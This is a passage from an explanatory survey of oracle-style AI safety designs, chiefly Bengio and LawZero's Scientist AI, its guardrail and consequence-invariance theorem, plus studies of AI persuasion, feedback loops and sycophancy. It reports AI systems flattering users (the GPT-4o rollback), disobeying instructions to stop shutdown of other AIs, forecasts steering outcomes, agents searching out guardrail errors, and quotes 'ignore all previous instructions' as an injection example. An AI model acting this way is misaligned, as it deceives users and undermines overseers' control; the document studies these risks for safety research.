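Bengio and colleagues accept that Scientist AI's answers could influence events, including through self-fulfilling forecasts. To avoid this, they propose asking how likely an event is if nobody ever sees the answer, for instance because the system's output is deleted immediately. This borrows erasure from the counterfactual oracle but makes it a hypothetical condition in the question instead of part of the scoring, so nobody has to discard real answers.

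In the earlier bank example, Scientist AI should then give the same forecast as the counterfactual oracle, and printing it would still make a run more likely. The proposal therefore has a second copy of the system check whether releasing the first copy's answer would cause harm. If the second copy predicted harm, the newspaper could withhold the forecast, although depositors who noticed it was missing might guess that it was bad.

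The imagined situation must also be possible according to what the system has learned. A conditional probability is one probability divided by another, and if the condition has probability zero, the result is 0/0. Any answer then satisfies the training objective, so the system could give one that influences people. Bengio and colleagues suggest rejecting questions with impossible premises, and also those with very improbable premises if harm could result. The designers would have to make sure that this doesn't rule out the questions meant to keep the system from influencing events.

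### If the true theory isn't on the list

Both harm bounds depend on the true theory having a prior above zero. If its prior is zero, an oracle can become very confident in a false theory. Suppose a coin is fair, but the oracle considers only two theories, that it lands heads 60% of the time or 40% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the first theory by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. After 1,000 flips, a difference of 32 between heads and tails would be quite ordinary, but it would give one theory odds of more than 400,000 to 1. With more flips, the oracle would eventually become just as sure of the other theory, and it would keep switching forever.

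In the independent case, the posterior still concentrates on the theories that best predict the data. But a theory can predict everyday data well and be badly wrong about a rare disaster.

The forum post *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* objects that nobody can independently check the assumption that the list includes the truth. To check it, people would have to know that the list contains an accurate model of everything relevant to harm, and if they knew that, they would already have much of what the guarantee was supposed to provide.

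The natural reply is to use a very broad prior. Scientist AI's prior sets no limit on a theory's length, so it should leave out far fewer possibilities than a short list would. But a broader prior also makes the bound more cautious. If describing the true theory takes 100 bits, that theory's prior probability is around 1 in 10³⁰, and 95% confidence requires α to be twenty times smaller still. The guardrail would then have to consider theories the data had almost ruled out, and some of them would probably predict disaster from almost any action.

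Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution as an open problem. More data may not solve it, because some simple theories can fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions. The guardrail can also prevent the agent from gathering the evidence that would correct it. If it blocks every attempt to heat the reactor, nobody will see the reactor stay stable at a higher temperature. One suggestion is to have a human mentor demonstrate safe actions, much as BoMAI's mentor explores on its behalf.

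### Approximating the posterior

Nobody can calculate the exact posterior over a realistic set of theories. In a forum post also called *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent*, one of the paper's co-authors agrees that obtaining the oracle is the hard part. The post describes the goal as "a safety case involving proofs" rather than a formal proof of safety.

Bengio answers that neural networks can approximate the posterior, and that the approximation should improve with more computing power even without more data. That would be an advantage over systems that become more dangerous as they become more capable. But the claim is about the limit of unlimited computing power, and a finite network can miss an important theory. The Scientist AI proposal compares the search to looking for every mountain in the world with only an altimeter, where the searcher cannot be sure of having found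 them all without visiting every spot.

This kind of error is especially serious for a cautious bound. If the network never finds the runaway theory, the estimated risk for the reactor drops from 60% to 2%, and nothing in the answer shows that a theory is missing. The proposal would include all existing scientific theories in the search, so that it at least covers what people have already thought of. For smaller errors, engineers could estimate how far off each probability might be and set a stricter limit to allow for it.

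An agent can also search for the guardrail's mistakes. If the guardrail wrongly approves one harmful action in a thousand, an agent that proposes 10,000 different harmful actions will get about ten through. Bengio and colleagues would therefore require the guardrail to be at least as capable as the agent and allow it extra time on suspicious cases. These precautions are sensible, but the harm bounds don't cover errors in estimating the posterior.

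### Deciding what counts as harm

The theorems treat harm as an event that either happens or doesn't, with a probability under every theory. Ordinary safety instructions are vaguer. For example, the plant's rule against "dangerous emissions" may or may not cover a small release of steam.

The proposal treats each reasonable interpretation of the rules as another uncertain hypothesis. If one interpretation with a probability of 95% permits the release and another with a probability of 5% forbids it, the average chance of a violation is 5%. A cautious guardrail would still block the release, because a plausible interpretation forbids it. This protects against picking the wrong interpretation, but the guardrail becomes more restrictive with every plausible interpretation added.

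The system must also learn about harm itself, not just what people write about it. Scientist AI would treat "someone wrote that the plant is safe" as an observation and "the plant is safe" as one possible cause. Other possible causes are that the writer was lying or mistaken. When asked which part of the plan might prove hardest, Bengio said he couldn't completely rule out that the meanings of such hidden causes would drift from what people intend, and he suggested tests to detect this. He also said that society should decide what counts as harm, preferably through democracy.

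### Turning the predictor into an agent

A predictor with no goals can still become part of a system that has them. Someone could write a program that repeatedly asks Scientist AI what an agent would do next to achieve some goal, carries out the answer, and adds the results to the next question. The program would supply the goal, the memory and the ability to act. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* argues that no theorem about training can rule this out.

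Bengio and colleagues agree that technical measures aren't enough. They propose using another copy of Scientist AI to screen questions and answers for dangerous uses, and they also call for security measures, laws and international treaties. A copy run without the screening could be used dangerously, so safety depends heavily on who can get access to the system.

Bengio also hopes eventually to build safe agents from Scientist AI. According to the proposal, an agent built this way, with its own guardrails, might allow stronger guarantees than a guardrail around an agent somebody else designed. That may well be true, but the arguments that Scientist AI has no goals would not apply to the agent. Its safety would depend on the goal people gave it and on whether the guardrail detected harmful ways of achieving that goal.

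## Training a predictor that never learns what its answers bring about, 2026

Most oracle designs take a capable system that may already have goals and limit what it can gain by pursuing them. LawZero hopes to train a system that never develops goals. In July 2026 it released a formal argument for this plan, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, which Bengio wrote with fifteen co-authors. They write that earlier proposals would contain a finished superintelligence, whereas they would train the AI "within the box". The box is mainly a rule that the effects of the system's answers must not influence its training.

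They worry about "implicit agency", goal-seeking that the designers never specified and may not be able to detect from the system's answers. They think both stages of training a modern language model can produce it. The model first learns to continue human writing, so it may learn to imitate human drives such as self-preservation. Developers then reward the answers that people like, which favours answers for their effect on the reader. In an April 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Bengio mentioned AI systems that had disobeyed instructions in order to stop people from shutting down other AIs. He found this hard to explain as reward-seeking but easy to explain as imitation. *AI Safety* (2026), a paper on safeguards for whole AI systems, suggests the same cause. Imitation is a plausible guess, though other parts of training might also contribute.

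### Facts and things people have said

LawZero would start by rewriting the training data, a step it calls contextualisation, so that every record is either a factual observation or a communication act. A factual observation reports a direct measurement, the output of a program, or a proven statement. A communication act reports that a particular source said something, with details such as when and where. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) point out in LawZero's non-technical white paper, *The Scientist AI*, that even when a claim is false, it is still true that someone made it. For example, Ptolemy wrote that the Sun revolves around the Earth.

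If the internet filled with text saying that the Earth is flat, an ordinary language model trained on it would become more likely to agree. A system trained on contextualised data should instead learn more about the people who say so. If a web page contains the words "ignore all previous instructions", the system should treat them as something somebody wrote rather than as an order. This might protect it from some common attacks, but not from an attacker who corrupts the contextualisation process itself.

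The system can't observe whether most claims are true, so it has to treat their truth as a hidden cause and infer it. Whenever a record reports that somebody claimed X, the system must consider "X is true" as part of the explanation and give it a probability. Outside mathematics and science, nearly all the records are communication acts, so without this rule the system would get little practice at judging facts there. With the rule, users can ask whether a bridge is safe, instead of whether an engineer would call it safe.

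This works only if the system learns to read the factual form as people intend it. It might instead learn to treat "the drug is safe" as "medical journals would accept that the drug is safe". The two readings usually agree, and records in which they agree can't be used to tell which one the system has learned, just as ordinary episodes couldn't rule out BoMAI's memory-cell model. Bengio and colleagues reply that the reading must also fit measurements, translations, contradictions and claims from other fields, so a wrong one should explain the whole collection less well. That seems reasonable, but they list it as an assumption to test, for instance by asking about the same claim in both forms and comparing the answers.

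Their definition specifies what the finished records must look like but not how to produce them. Somebody still has to decide which measurements count as verified, and software would have to sort most of the rest. A false statement mistakenly accepted as fact would enter the data as certain. The researchers suggest checking data quality and having the system decline to answer more often where safety is at stake.

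### Following one question through the system

The trained network, or predictor, takes a context x and a statement y, and returns Q(y | x), its probability that y is true given x. Training uses a loss J that is zero only when every answer equals the exact posterior probability given a fixed set of records. Nobody can calculate that posterior, so the designers need a loss that is lowest at the correct answers but doesn't require them to know those answers.

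LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives a toy example. A user asks how likely it is that doing X, Y and Z would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. A second model, the explainer, proposes intermediate statements that bear on the answer, and the predictor gives each one a probability. The explainer might propose, for example, that step Y needs equipment the user doesn't have. Suppose the predictor thinks this 40% likely, and puts the chance of success at 10% if it is true and 85% if it is false. The answer is then

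q = 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.85 = 0.55,

which is the figure in LawZero's example. The system can repeat this with other sets of statements and average the results.

Fornasiere and colleagues, who call the two parts a generator and an estimator, think that only the estimator has to be neutral. They accept that the generator may sometimes produce misleading or self-serving arguments, because the estimator judges them. If the estimator's probabilities were perfectly consistent, the choice of intermediate statements would not change the average. A real network's probabilities won't be perfectly consistent, so a biased generator could still skew the answer by picking statements that the estimator misjudges.

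The 55% does not go straight to the user. A program called the scaffold first uses the predictor as a guardrail, asking how likely a harmful event H is if the system releases the answer, and how likely it is if the system releases nothing. It then calculates

Δ = logit Q(H | c, do(q)) − logit Q(H | c, do(nothing)),

and treats a negative result as zero. Here c is the context, do(q) stands for releasing the answer q, and logit(p) is the natural logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p). If Δ reaches a threshold α, the scaffold withholds the answer and returns "noprediction".

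In LawZero's example, the chance of harm is 30% if the system releases the answer. LawZero gives no figure for the chance of harm if the system withholds it, but suppose it is 10%. Releasing the answer would then raise the odds of harm from 1:9 to 3:7, which makes Δ about 1.35. With α = 0.1, which allows the odds to rise by about a tenth, the system would return "noprediction". If the user already had good instructions and the risk were 30% with or without the answer, Δ would be zero and the system would answer, because the guardrail measures only the risk that the answer adds.

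Since the guardrail compares odds, it is very strict about rare harms. An answer that raised a risk from 1 in a million to 4 in a million would have roughly the same Δ as the toxin answer. The rule also assumes that silence is the cautious choice. A town that relied on the system for flood warnings might take silence for an all-clear, and Bengio and colleagues say such cases need a separate analysis.

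### What training must ignore

Consequence-invariance has an informal and a formal version. Informally, nothing in the loss, the updates or the choice between saved versions of the network may favour a predictor because of the effects of its answers. It makes no difference whether those effects have already happened or somebody only predicts or wants them. This rules out:

- reinforcement learning from the results of the system's answers, including readers' approval
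- choosing between saved versions according to how accurate their forecasts proved after release
- training the network to do well on the situations it expects to face later

Population-based training breaks the rule if it copies the learners that did best on live questions. This kind of training led Krueger's short-sighted learners to change their own future data. The invented publisher also broke the rule by repeatedly copying the most accurate bank forecasters, and ended up with forecasters that always announced a run.

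The predictor may still learn to forecast consequences, even those of its own answers. Outcomes observed after release can't affect the current training run, but developers may add them to the records for the next one. If those records show that a newspaper printed a forecast shortly before a bank run, the next predictor can learn that forecasts cause runs. However, the rule covers the training process, not everything its owners do. If a company discards predictors that annoy its customers and trains more like those that please them, it is again, more slowly, selecting predictors for the consequences of their answers.

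The formal version treats the rule as a symmetry. Consider all the ways the world might go. A "shuffle", σ, exchanges possible futures for one another, leaving the past unchanged and preserving every prior probability. Suppose that a council will build a hospital in either Eastby or Westby, and that the towns are alike in every way that matters. One shuffle swaps their futures. Applying it to a predictor Q gives another predictor, σQ, which answers each question as Q would answer the shuffled question:

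(σQ)(y | x) = Q(σy | σx).

A predictor is consequence-invariant if σQ = Q for every shuffle, and a loss is consequence-invariant if J(σQ) = J(Q). For a training process, the condition is

ν(σQₜ | σQₜ₋₁) = ν(Qₜ | Qₜ₋₁),

where ν gives the probability that one update turns the predictor Qₜ₋₁ into Qₜ. Suppose two predictors are equally accurate, but people's reactions to the first tend to bring the hospital to Eastby and reactions to the second tend to bring it to Westby. A loss that favoured the first for that reason would favour the second after the towns changed places, so it would fail the test.

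Bengio and colleagues prove that the exact posterior passes. The data, D, belong to the past, so no shuffle alters them, and shuffles preserve prior probabilities. It follows that

P(σy, σx, D) / P(σx, D) = P(y, x, D) / P(x, D),

where the left side is the posterior's answer to the shuffled question and the right side is its answer to the original.

One of their examples shows what the condition can prevent. A marker starts at 0 on a number line and moves one step left or right at a time. The chance that it moves right equals the predictor's published forecast, as long as the forecast is between 25% and 75%. Every forecast in that range is accurate, so accuracy alone doesn't favour any of them. A predictor could steer the marker towards +5 by forecasting 75% whenever the marker is to the left of +5 and 25% whenever it is to the right. An invariant predictor can't do this from every position.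 Left and right are mirror images here, so if it forecasts 75% at +3, it must forecast 25% at −3, which makes the marker likely to move away from +5.

A predictor that always steers the marker towards 0 is its own mirror image, though, so it still meets the condition. Bengio and colleagues rule this out in a second example by putting the marker on a ring and starting it at a random point. All positions are then equivalent, so an invariant predictor can't steer towards any particular one. How much protection the condition gives elsewhere depends on how many such symmetries a situation has, which they haven't analysed.

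A predictor that answers 50% to every question is also invariant, so meeting the condition doesn't show that a predictor is accurate. Outsiders also can't easily check the condition by asking a system questions. Bengio and colleagues call the condition a strong requirement that they may eventually want to relax, and they leave its exact relation to the informal rule for future work.

### Answers that change the outcome

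A predictor that ignores how its answers affect events will make mistakes, but one that accounts for those effects might choose self-fulfilling answers. To try to avoid both problems, Fornasiere and colleagues would ask the system during training only how likely an event would be if the system answered q, for several values of q. They would never ask it to choose between those values.

For the bank discussed earlier, the correct replies would include a 27% risk of a run if the published answer were 0.15, 55% if it were 0.50 and 75% if it were 0.75.

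In the July design, the scaffold then looks for an answer that would still be right after publication:

q = Q(y | x, do(q)).

The fixed point is 0.75. The guardrail compares this 75% risk of a run with the 15% risk if the newspaper prints no forecast. Publication would raise the odds seventeenfold, so the scaffold withholds the forecast if the designers count a bank run as harmful. With a counterfactual oracle, the newspaper could have printed 0.15.

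Some questions have several fixed points. The white paper suggests choosing between them without regard to consequences, for example by picking the one that commits least about the future. For the bank where forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each prove accurate, that might be 60%, the closest to even odds. The July paper lets the scaffold select the forecast with the lowest predicted harm, here 10%. That is better for depositors, but it steers the outcome. Bengio and colleagues accept this because people can read and audit the scaffold's rules, whereas a preference inside a neural network may stay hidden.

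Other questions have no fixed point, such as the one about the bank whose regulator steps in whenever a forecast reaches 0.5. For that question, the scaffold may pick 0.5, the forecast with the smallest mismatch.

All of this depends on good answers to the "if you were to output q" questions, and Fornasiere and colleagues admit that ensuring accuracy here "remains an open problem". One difficulty is that each real event follows at most one published answer, so nobody can observe what would have happened after a different one. Another is separating what an answer causes from what it reveals. A 90% risk printed in a newspaper is normally evidence that the bank is weak. But when asked what would happen if the system gave that answer regardless of the facts, the predictor must account for frightened depositors without lowering its estimate of the bank's reserves.

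The July paper suggests adding small, artificial cases of forecasts that affect their own outcomes to the training data. It also requires that the same causal laws govern past and future, so that a predictor can learn from how depositors reacted to human forecasters. That should help, but people might react quite differently to an AI they trusted more than any newspaper.

### How the theorem limits the chance of a dangerous predictor

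A perfectly trained predictor would match the posterior. Real training stops short of that, and the network might pass through a dangerous stage on the way. The paper's main result, Theorem 5.26, concerns every step of training, and the argument goes as follows:

1. Choose a harmful event H and a limit, A_safe. Call a predictor dangerous if using it, with its guardrail, would raise the log-odds of H by more than A_safe compared with a system that never answers. The exact posterior supplies the probabilities for this comparison.
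2. Sort all possible predictors into bands by training loss, so that each band contains predictors that are about equally far from the posterior.
3. In each band, find the fraction of randomly initialised networks that are dangerous. Call the largest of these fractions R_shell.
4. Let C_bad be the most by which training can multiply the dangerous fraction in any band.
5. In every band, the dangerous fraction after training is then at most C_bad · R_shell. The same limit applies to an average over the bands, so

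   probability that the trained predictor is dangerous ≤ C_bad · R_shell.

The theorem uses bands to compare predictors of similar skill. Nearly all random networks are useless and have a high loss, so showing that few of them are dangerous would reveal little about a skilled predictor.

These invented figures show how the bound works:

| Loss | Dangerous at the start, per billion | Multiplied by training | Dangerous after training, per billion | Chance that training is in this band |
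|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 | 10 | 10 | 5% |
| Middle | 4 | 100 | 400 | 25% |
| Low | 2 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 70% |

The chance of a dangerous predictor is about 1.5 in a million, which is the average of the fourth column weighted by the fifth. The theorem's limit is 4 in a million, which is the largest starting fraction, 4 per billion, times the largest multiplier, 1,000.

The usefulness of the theorem's limit depends on how small the two quantities are. The theorem requires only that C_bad be finite. With a finite number of bands, even a training process that always produces a dangerous predictor can easily meet that requirement. If training multiplied the dangerous fraction in the low band by 500 million, every predictor in that band would be dangerous. The limit would then be 2, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1.

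### Why dangerous predictors should be rare

Bengio and colleagues consider harms that a single ordinary mistake is unlikely to cause. To cause such a harm, the predictor would have to make a few very large errors or underestimate the risk on many questions in a way that fitted one plan. Its other answers would also have to be good enough to keep its loss low.

In their example, the system acts as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and the harm is severe damage to 100 initially healthy users. Suppose harming each user takes 100 conversational turns that the guardrail wrongly approves, for a total of 10,000 errors. If 1% of predictors would make any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction that would make all 10,000 would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

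The researchers stress that this figure is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. Errors in neural networks often have a common source. If 1% of predictors shared a misconception, such as the belief that warm and supportive messages are always harmless, they might approve all 10,000 turns, which would make the dangerous fraction 1 in 100. A chatbot whose users reward it for warmth might well end up exploiting this weakness without anyone planning the harm.

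An appendix makes the argument geometrically. It represents a predictor's errors as an arrow with one component for each of a million questions, and the loss fixes the arrow's length. If 10,000 of the components concern the harmful plan, they account for 1% of the squared length on average when the arrow points in a random direction. If the plan requires them to account for 10%, the fraction of arrows that reach that share is below e⁻⁷²⁰⁰⁰.

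Bengio and colleagues allow for three things that could make dangerous predictors more common: a biased starting distribution, the number of different patterns that would cause the harm, and any accidental help from training. Each adds to the exponent. They expect the last two to grow at most in proportion to the number of coordinated errors, here 10,000, which might leave a large margin. But if the plan required only 2% of the squared length instead of 10%, the exponent would be about −2,000, and corrections of that size could cancel it. The argument is therefore much stronger for harms that need a very unusual concentration of errors. The researchers acknowledge that it also weakens if the harmful errors lie in directions that barely affect the loss.

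Their case for a small C_bad relies on consequence-invariance. If nothing in training rewards harmful effects, training can favour dangerous predictors only by accident, because they share some feature that it does favour. This removes the most obvious way to get a harmful system, but it doesn't show that the accidental effect is weak. Training might favour a dangerous version of the chatbot's guardrail in this way if supportive messages in the training data were usually harmless.

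### What is proved, argued and assumed

The paper labels its formal results separately from its informal ones, and the safety case needs both:

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| The chance of a dangerous predictor is at most C_bad · R_shell | Proved, given a finite C_bad |
| The exact posterior is consequence-invariant | Proved, given the model of the world |
| Dangerous predictors are rare at every level of loss | Argued, but not established for any specific harm |
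| Training does not make them much more common | Argued from the lack of any reward for consequences |
| The best explanations of what people say usually involve facts about the world | Assumed, with informal support |
| The predictor approaches the posterior as computing power grows | Assumed |
| The possible models of the world include a correct one | Required |
| A guardrail using the exact posterior would be safe enough over a whole deployment | Assumed, and needs checking in each case |

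Checking each answer separately doesn't guarantee the last of these. Suppose every answer raises the log-odds of harm by 0.05, and the threshold is 0.1. The guardrail would approve them all, but if the effects added up, a hundred answers would multiply the odds of harm by about 148 and raise a risk of 1 in 10,000 to about 1.5%. The researchers suggest giving the system a total risk budget for all its answers, but they leave the details to future work.

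The definition of danger also uses the posterior's probabilities. If the data don't show that a chemical is toxic, the posterior may rate it as safe. A predictor that gave the same rating would count as safe under the theorem, even if people died. Bengio and colleagues treat whether the posterior rates hazards correctly as a question separate from their theorems. A broad prior and a cautious guardrail may help with hazards that the evidence leaves open, but not with those that misleading evidence seems to rule out.

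Readers who doubt the argument about C_bad can rely instead on a simpler result. If the predictor converges to the posterior, and a guardrail using the posterior would be safe enough, the system becomes safe in the limit. Like BoMAI's guarantee, this result does not cover what happens before the limit.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the announcement of the paper, describes the chance of training a dangerous system as extremely small "under clearly stated conditions", but says this is not an absolute guarantee. The case doesn't cover deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes or larger agents built on the predictor. According to the paper, the case also covers only one predictor at a time. Two newspapers with separate systems could therefore still influence each other's forecasts, as counterfactual oracles could.

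### Objections and replies

One objection is that a network may contain knowledge that never appears in its answers. AI safety researchers call the problem of extracting it "eliciting latent knowledge". Bengio and colleagues reply that the explainer must put its reasoning into words and the predictor checks every statement, so a false but plausible explanation should lead to contradictions that raise the loss. They concede that some of what a network represents might be impossible to put into words. A hidden planner could exist in that part, but they argue that it could cause serious harm only through coordinated errors, which the theorem is meant to make unlikely. This reply therefore depends on how strong the case is that R_shell and C_bad are small.

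Another objection is that the posterior might come to favour the theory that a hidden, hostile agent is behind the data. The researchers answer that a predictor that favoured this theory would also predict harm from the agent, so the guardrail would withhold more answers. This is convincing if the predictor reports the theory honestly, since it can favour the theory without being hostile itself.

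*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum post, argues that even a successful Scientist AI would run into the same alignment failures as AI agents, and that the method falls short in both theory and practice. It also questions whether an AI could predict the world without being able to model itself. The July design partly addresses this objection because it represents the system's published answers as events with causes and effects. Its forecasts therefore don't have to describe a world in which nobody hears them.

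*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* questioned whether anyone could independently check the premises of the earlier harm bounds, and the same question arises here. Developers can inspect a training program and confirm that it uses no feedback from deployed answers. It is much harder to confirm that C_bad is small, because that means confirming that training doesn't favour dangerous predictors. The paper acknowledges that nobody can directly compute either C_bad or R_shell in practice.

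Bengio now sees turning the predictor into an agent as the next step. He told 80,000 Hours that the same network could both choose actions and estimate their harm, and that developers could train it not to exploit questions where its harm estimates were unreliable. He believes similar mathematics would apply to such an agent, but the July paper doesn't establish this. It warns that training the predictor itself on the results of its actions would bring back the pressure that consequence-invariance is meant to remove.

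Cost and timing are further obstacles. Wiblin estimated that a monitor as capable as the AI it watches would roughly double the computing bill. Bengio broadly agreed, though he thought a guardrail specialised in predicting harm could be smaller. An agent would need about as much computing power as the leading models, more than LawZero can afford. *AI Safety* recommends combining Scientist AI with independent checks and operational controls, so that a failure in one layer isn't necessarily a disaster. That seems wise whether or not the theorem's premises hold.

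Bengio and colleagues suggest ways to test those premises. Researchers could train many predictors from different random starting points and search for dangerous ones among those with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that dangerous predictors are rare, but the search could not prove the claim because it might miss some. Researchers could also check whether anything available to the training process, such as the size of its updates, helps identify predictors that underestimate harm. If so, training might favour them by accident.

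The full design requires training a model from scratch on contextualised data. Early experiments may instead adapt an existing language model, which is cheaper. Bengio expects the first versions to be "scrappy" systems to which "probably the math doesn't apply", but he thinks they could still be useful as guardrails. No published experiment yet seems to have measured how rare dangerous predictors are or how strongly training favours them.

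## Whether question-answering systems in use meet the assumptions, 2025 to 2026

LawZero's first predictors may be adapted language models, so it matters how far today's language models depart from the assumptions behind an oracle. Chatbots were not built to satisfy the independence assumptions, under which an answer does not change later questions, its own target or its scoring. Researchers have recently measured several of these effects, including how much an answer can change its reader.

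### How far text alone can move a reader

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI or a person who tried to persuade them, without being told which it was, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The AI persuaders were leading models of the time, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

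| Human persuaders | Number | Shift compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them then had eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. The AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

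In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from the volume of text it produced. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it lost its lead over the coached debaters but was still as persuasive as they were, and they moved people by almost 10 points. This is some support for limiting an oracle's output, but messages of about fifty words still leave far more room for influence than a choice from a short list.

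These results are strong evidence that a system confined to text can change what people believe and do. Because the researchers instructed the AI to persuade, the results are not evidence that a system trained to answer accurately would have an incentive to do so, in the sense used in the causal diagrams.

The participants were also paid volunteers talking to strangers, and most of the effect faded. Among those who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. So a system forecasting public opinion would influence the outcome most when the outcome comes soon after its conversations. If a tenth of the public talked to such a system the day before a poll, and each person moved by 12.9 points, average agreement would shift by about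 1.3 points, a small change that could still matter to a forecast of a close result.

### Answers that shape the next question

The assumption that answers don't affect later questions fails within a single conversation. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) formally states that the distribution of a user's first message depends only on the user, but that the distribution of each later message also depends on the model's earlier replies. Replacing the model therefore changes the later questions users ask.

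*Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) observed that users behaved differently with two chatbots that answered health questions. One, called Wayfinding AI, asked users for more context, and they often replied with details such as whether a rash itched. With the other, an ordinary chatbot, users were more likely to volunteer information, change the subject or stop earlier.

In the real chat records studied in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), roughly a third of users' messages reacted to an earlier answer. About 27% asked the system to try again and explained what was wrong, another 5% asked again without explaining, and about 1% gave praise. The total excludes new requests that an earlier answer may have prompted.

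A designer could try to restore the assumption by wiping the system's memory after every answer. *Beyond the Final Prompt* (2026) suggests that this would make the answers less satisfactory. It compared answers to a user's last message alone with answers that took the whole conversation into account, and estimated that 44.7% differed materially. An automated judge gave the answers with full context an average of 3.80 out of 4 for satisfaction, compared with 3.31 for the others. Like Armstrong's resets, wiping the system's memory would also leave the users' own memories intact.

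Alternatively, the designer could count the whole conversation as one question. The system would then have written part of its own question. That alone doesn't give it an incentive to steer the user, but training that rewards the total score over several turns does, as in the pump example.

### Answers that return as training data

Answers can also affect later systems. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models a community of one AI and N − 1 users, all estimating the same quantity. Each user makes independent measurements and also hears the AI's opinion, which is based partly on the users' own beliefs. The users treat that opinion as independent evidence, so they count their own beliefs twice, and the AI then learns from their updated beliefs.

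Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives to each user's belief, and λ₂ the weight each user gives to the AI's. Qiu and colleagues prove that everyone eventually reaches the truth if

(N − 1) · λ₁ · λ₂ ≤ 1,

and that above this threshold the community becomes confident in a false value. With 100 users and both weights at 0.05, the left side is 0.25 and the community finds the truth. With both weights at 0.2, it is 4 and the community goes wrong, even though everyone heavily discounts everyone else. The model leaves out fact-checking and anything the AI learns without people's help, both of which could break the loop. People may also give each opinion less weight as the group grows.

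The same researchers looked for signs of such a loop in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT models. The variety of ideas in users' messages dropped suddenly after the release of some new versions and stayed lower, though in other cases it rose. The drops fit the hypothesis, but new versions differ from old ones in many ways, so the timing can't show that learning from users caused them.

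The web, the largest source of text for training language models, gives model output a much broader route into training data. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24% of web pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited, up from almost none before 2022. The share was 11.6% on the most widely linked sites and 27.5% on the least widely linked. The estimates are based on 5.1 million pages from 2019 to 2026 and corrected for the errors of the software that detects AI text. They don't show how much AI text gets through developers' filters into training data.

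LawZero's rules permit a system's past answers in later training data only if they are labelled as statements from a particular source. An ordinary web page may give no sign that an AI wrote it. If a chatbot's forecast of a bank run appears on hundreds of pages without attribution, the next model may treat it as the independent judgement of hundreds of people.

A trait can also spread through a developer's own training process. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. A reward meant for an optional "Nerdy" personality had favoured such answers in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited. That personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but two thirds of its mentions of goblins. The habit also spread to answers without the personality. OpenAI reuses text that its models generate during training, and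 it later found many examples of the habit in the data for fine-tuning GPT-5.5. That model never had the Nerdy personality but mentioned the creatures more often than its predecessor.

The goblins were harmless, and readers' reactions played no part in this loop. Employees and users noticed the goblins because they were so odd. A tendency to slightly overstate the risk of bank runs could spread in the same way and would be much harder to notice.

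### When the reader's approval becomes the score

Many developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of the chatbots' answers. They adjust the chatbot to earn higher ratings, often using a second model trained to predict them. The score then depends on the reader's reaction, which the answer helps to produce. This breaks the assumption that answers don't affect their scoring, even if no one tampers with the record.

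Suppose someone asks whether a flawed business plan is sound. An honest "no" scores 1 for accuracy and 0.4 for approval, while a flattering "yes" scores 0 for accuracy and 0.7 for approval. If accuracy and approval each make up half of the total score, the honest answer scores higher, 0.70 to 0.35. Reducing accuracy's share below about 23% is alone enough to make the flattering answer score higher.

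Something like this may have happened at OpenAI in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an update to GPT-4o added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new reward and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting this behaviour. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly "off", but OpenAI released it, partly because people in a small trial liked it. Three days after completing the release, it began a full rollback. Consequence-invariant training forbids using a trial this way, because readers' reactions influenced which version of the model was released.

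In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users. They gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had voted that the writer was in the wrong in every case. On average, the models told the writer that they were not at fault in 51% of cases.

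Cheng and colleagues then asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic AI. After eight rounds, those who talked to the sycophantic AI rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of how right they were, and were less willing to repair the relationship. But they also rated the AI's responses 9% higher in quality, so training on such ratings would reward sycophancy. Hackenburg's participants also judged accuracy unreliably, since the share of false claims they heard had almost no connection with whether they thought their partner had lied.

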